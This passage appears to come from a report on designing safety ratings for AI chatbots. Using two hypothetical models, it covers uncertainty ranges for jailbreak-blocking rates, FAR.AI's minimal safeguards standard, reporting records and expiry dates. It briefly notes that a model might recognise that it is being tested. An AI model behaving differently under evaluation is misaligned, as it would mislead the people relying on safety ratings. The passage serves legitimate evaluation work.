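Heron and Kestrel also differ in how certain their results are. Kestrel blocked 37 of 50 cyberattacks, so its true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 84%. Heron was tested on 1,000 attacks, and its true rate is probably between 52% and 58%. Kestrel's cyber safeguards therefore look better even at the low end of its range. Kestrel's average across all categories could be from about 69% to 83%, so Heron's six-point lead on the average could be luck.

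A designer could add a score for strength of evidence to the average, but then a well-documented weakness would raise a model's grade. The designer could instead publish the lower end of each range. Kestrel's cyber result would then be 60%, and a larger test of 1,000 attacks with the same success rate would raise it to 71%. This would give developers a reason to pay for better tests, though small companies might get poor grades mainly because they could afford fewer tests.

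Statistical ranges account only for chance variation and don't show whether the tester was independent, whether the test resembled real use, or whether the model recognised it as a test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that the most common biological tests in developers' reports are public ones that models have quickly saturated. Developers disclose too little about most of the others for outsiders to judge their quality. A biological hazard level could therefore look precise even if the evidence for it is weak.

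A separate evidence level with three grades would be simple enough for most readers. Strong evidence would require a large test of the released product by an independent tester, with results that another group had reproduced. Moderate evidence would lack one of these features, and limited evidence would lack more. If the evidence were too poor even for the "limited" grade, the rater should write "not rated", because a blank or a middling grade could look reassuring.

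### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard as a shared minimum

A designer can also avoid some of these choices by setting a minimum that every model must pass, such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0, from July 2026, covers the same areas as the AI Security Leaderboard, namely help with weapons and cyberattacks.

FAR.AI based the minimum on what the industry already does. Timm and colleagues explain that deciding how secure a model ought to be would take detailed risk modelling, whereas a minimum can simply require known defences that several developers already use. To meet it, a developer needs reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, such that "no known or readily discoverable instance" of the leaderboard's jailbreak techniques reliably produces usable help. FAR.AI took most of these techniques from public sources, and it judges reliability by the leaderboard's 75% cut point.

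Developers cannot easily argue that the standard is technically impossible, because other companies already run the required defences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the AI they buy to meet the standard, or use it to decide which models need more testing. A developer that fails may still need time to catch up, since the strongest safeguards FAR.AI tested took more than a year to develop.

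Passing doesn't mean a model is safe. Like the leaderboard, version 1.0 has no adaptive attacks, no tests of agents and no penalty for refusing harmless requests. It also leaves out harms such as manipulation and loss of control, and FAR.AI has tested only closed models against it. The attacks FAR.AI ran are a tiny sample of more than 100 million possible combinations, so a clean result is evidence that a model meets the standard, but not proof.

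The larger limitation is that the minimum, like a relative grade, depends on what other developers do, so it would be too low if the whole industry had poor defences. The minimum will probably become stricter as defences improve, but nobody has worked out how much risk remains when every model passes. A regulator could use it now as a first filter while developing a minimum based on acceptable risk.

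Heron's and Kestrel's percentages don't show whether either would meet the standard's minimum. A model that blocked 97% of attacks could still have one jailbreak that worked every time. The rating should therefore report separately whether a model meets the minimum, and give the version of the standard.

### The record behind a rating

A rating is hard to check or compare unless the rater publishes the method. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) worked with 23 experts on STREAM, a standard for reporting what a test measured, how the tester ran it and how the result affected decisions. Its first version covers chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM to compare reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked, so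 a common form would have made all three more informative.

The table shows what such a form might contain for Kestrel's public service.

| Entry | Kestrel's record | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and release | Version 2.1, public service, filters on | Applying the rating to the downloadable version |
| Test settings | 50 attacks per area, no tools, high reasoning effort, filter blocks count as refusals | Comparing results from different tests |
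| Tester | The developer's safety team | Mistaking an internal test for an independent one |
| Payer | The developer | Overlooking a conflict of interest |
| Test date | 12 October 2026 | Assuming that the test covered later attacks |
| Expiry | 12 April 2027, or any earlier change to the model or filters | Relying on an old result |
| Reason for change | Cyber result fell from 80% to 74% because the tester added new attacks; the model is unchanged | Concluding that the product got worse |

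Test settings can affect results even within one study. Timm and colleagues let Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol write up to 128,000 tokens per answer, but capped four of the other models at 8,192. A low cap could cut off a harmful answer and make a model look safer. Because the team published the caps and found that answers may have been cut off in fewer than 0.1% of cases, readers can see that the caps probably didn't affect the ranking.

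A rating needs an expiry date because attackers discover new methods, which can weaken a product's safeguards even if the product hasn't changed. Six months would match the longest interval that Anthropic allows between its Risk Reports. A shorter period would keep ratings more current but cost more, and small raters might not keep up. The rater should mark old ratings as expired instead of deleting them, so that readers can tell a product whose rating has lapsed from one that nobody has tested.

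Some events, most clearly the release of a new model version, should trigger a new test before then. Grok 4.5 had none of Grok 4.3's universal biological jailbreaks, but in FAR.AI's expert-guided tests it had a similar or greater number of jailbreaks in each of the other four areas. Keeping the old rating would have missed the improvement in biology and any new weaknesses elsewhere. A serious new jailbreak should also prompt a review, and GovAI recommends that developers report how they reassess safeguards after such findings.

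When a rating changes, the rater should state whether the product, the test, the evidence or the scale changed. If the rater has redefined its levels, it should also publish the old result on the new scale where the original data allow it.

### What each reader needs

Few people will read the whole record, so the rater has to decide what to put first for each audience.

| Reader | Most useful parts |
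|---|---|
| The public | Coloured summary grade, the release it covers, evidence level and expiry date |
| Buyers | Separate results for their intended use, refusals of harmless requests, test settings |
| Regulators | Hazard level, worst result for the least protected release, result on the minimum, confidential test details |
| Insurers | Numbers of attempts and failures, ranges of uncertainty, number of users, history of changes |

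Everyone who uses a rating should be able to see who ran the test and who paid for it. Regulators also need details that would be dangerous to publish, such as the exact attacks that worked. FAR.AI publishes a redacted report and offers the full version on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

Insurers have taken an interest in such evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits, includes contributors from the AI Underwriting Company and the product-testing firm UL Solutions. Insurers have to estimate how often claims will occur, so a letter grade is of little use to them. If an insurer expected 1,000 cyberattack attempts a year through each chatbot's public service, it could estimate that about 450 would get past Heron's safeguards and 260 past Kestrel's. It would then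 need to estimate how many of those would cause a loss, and would probably charge Kestrel's developer extra until an independent tester had repeated the test.
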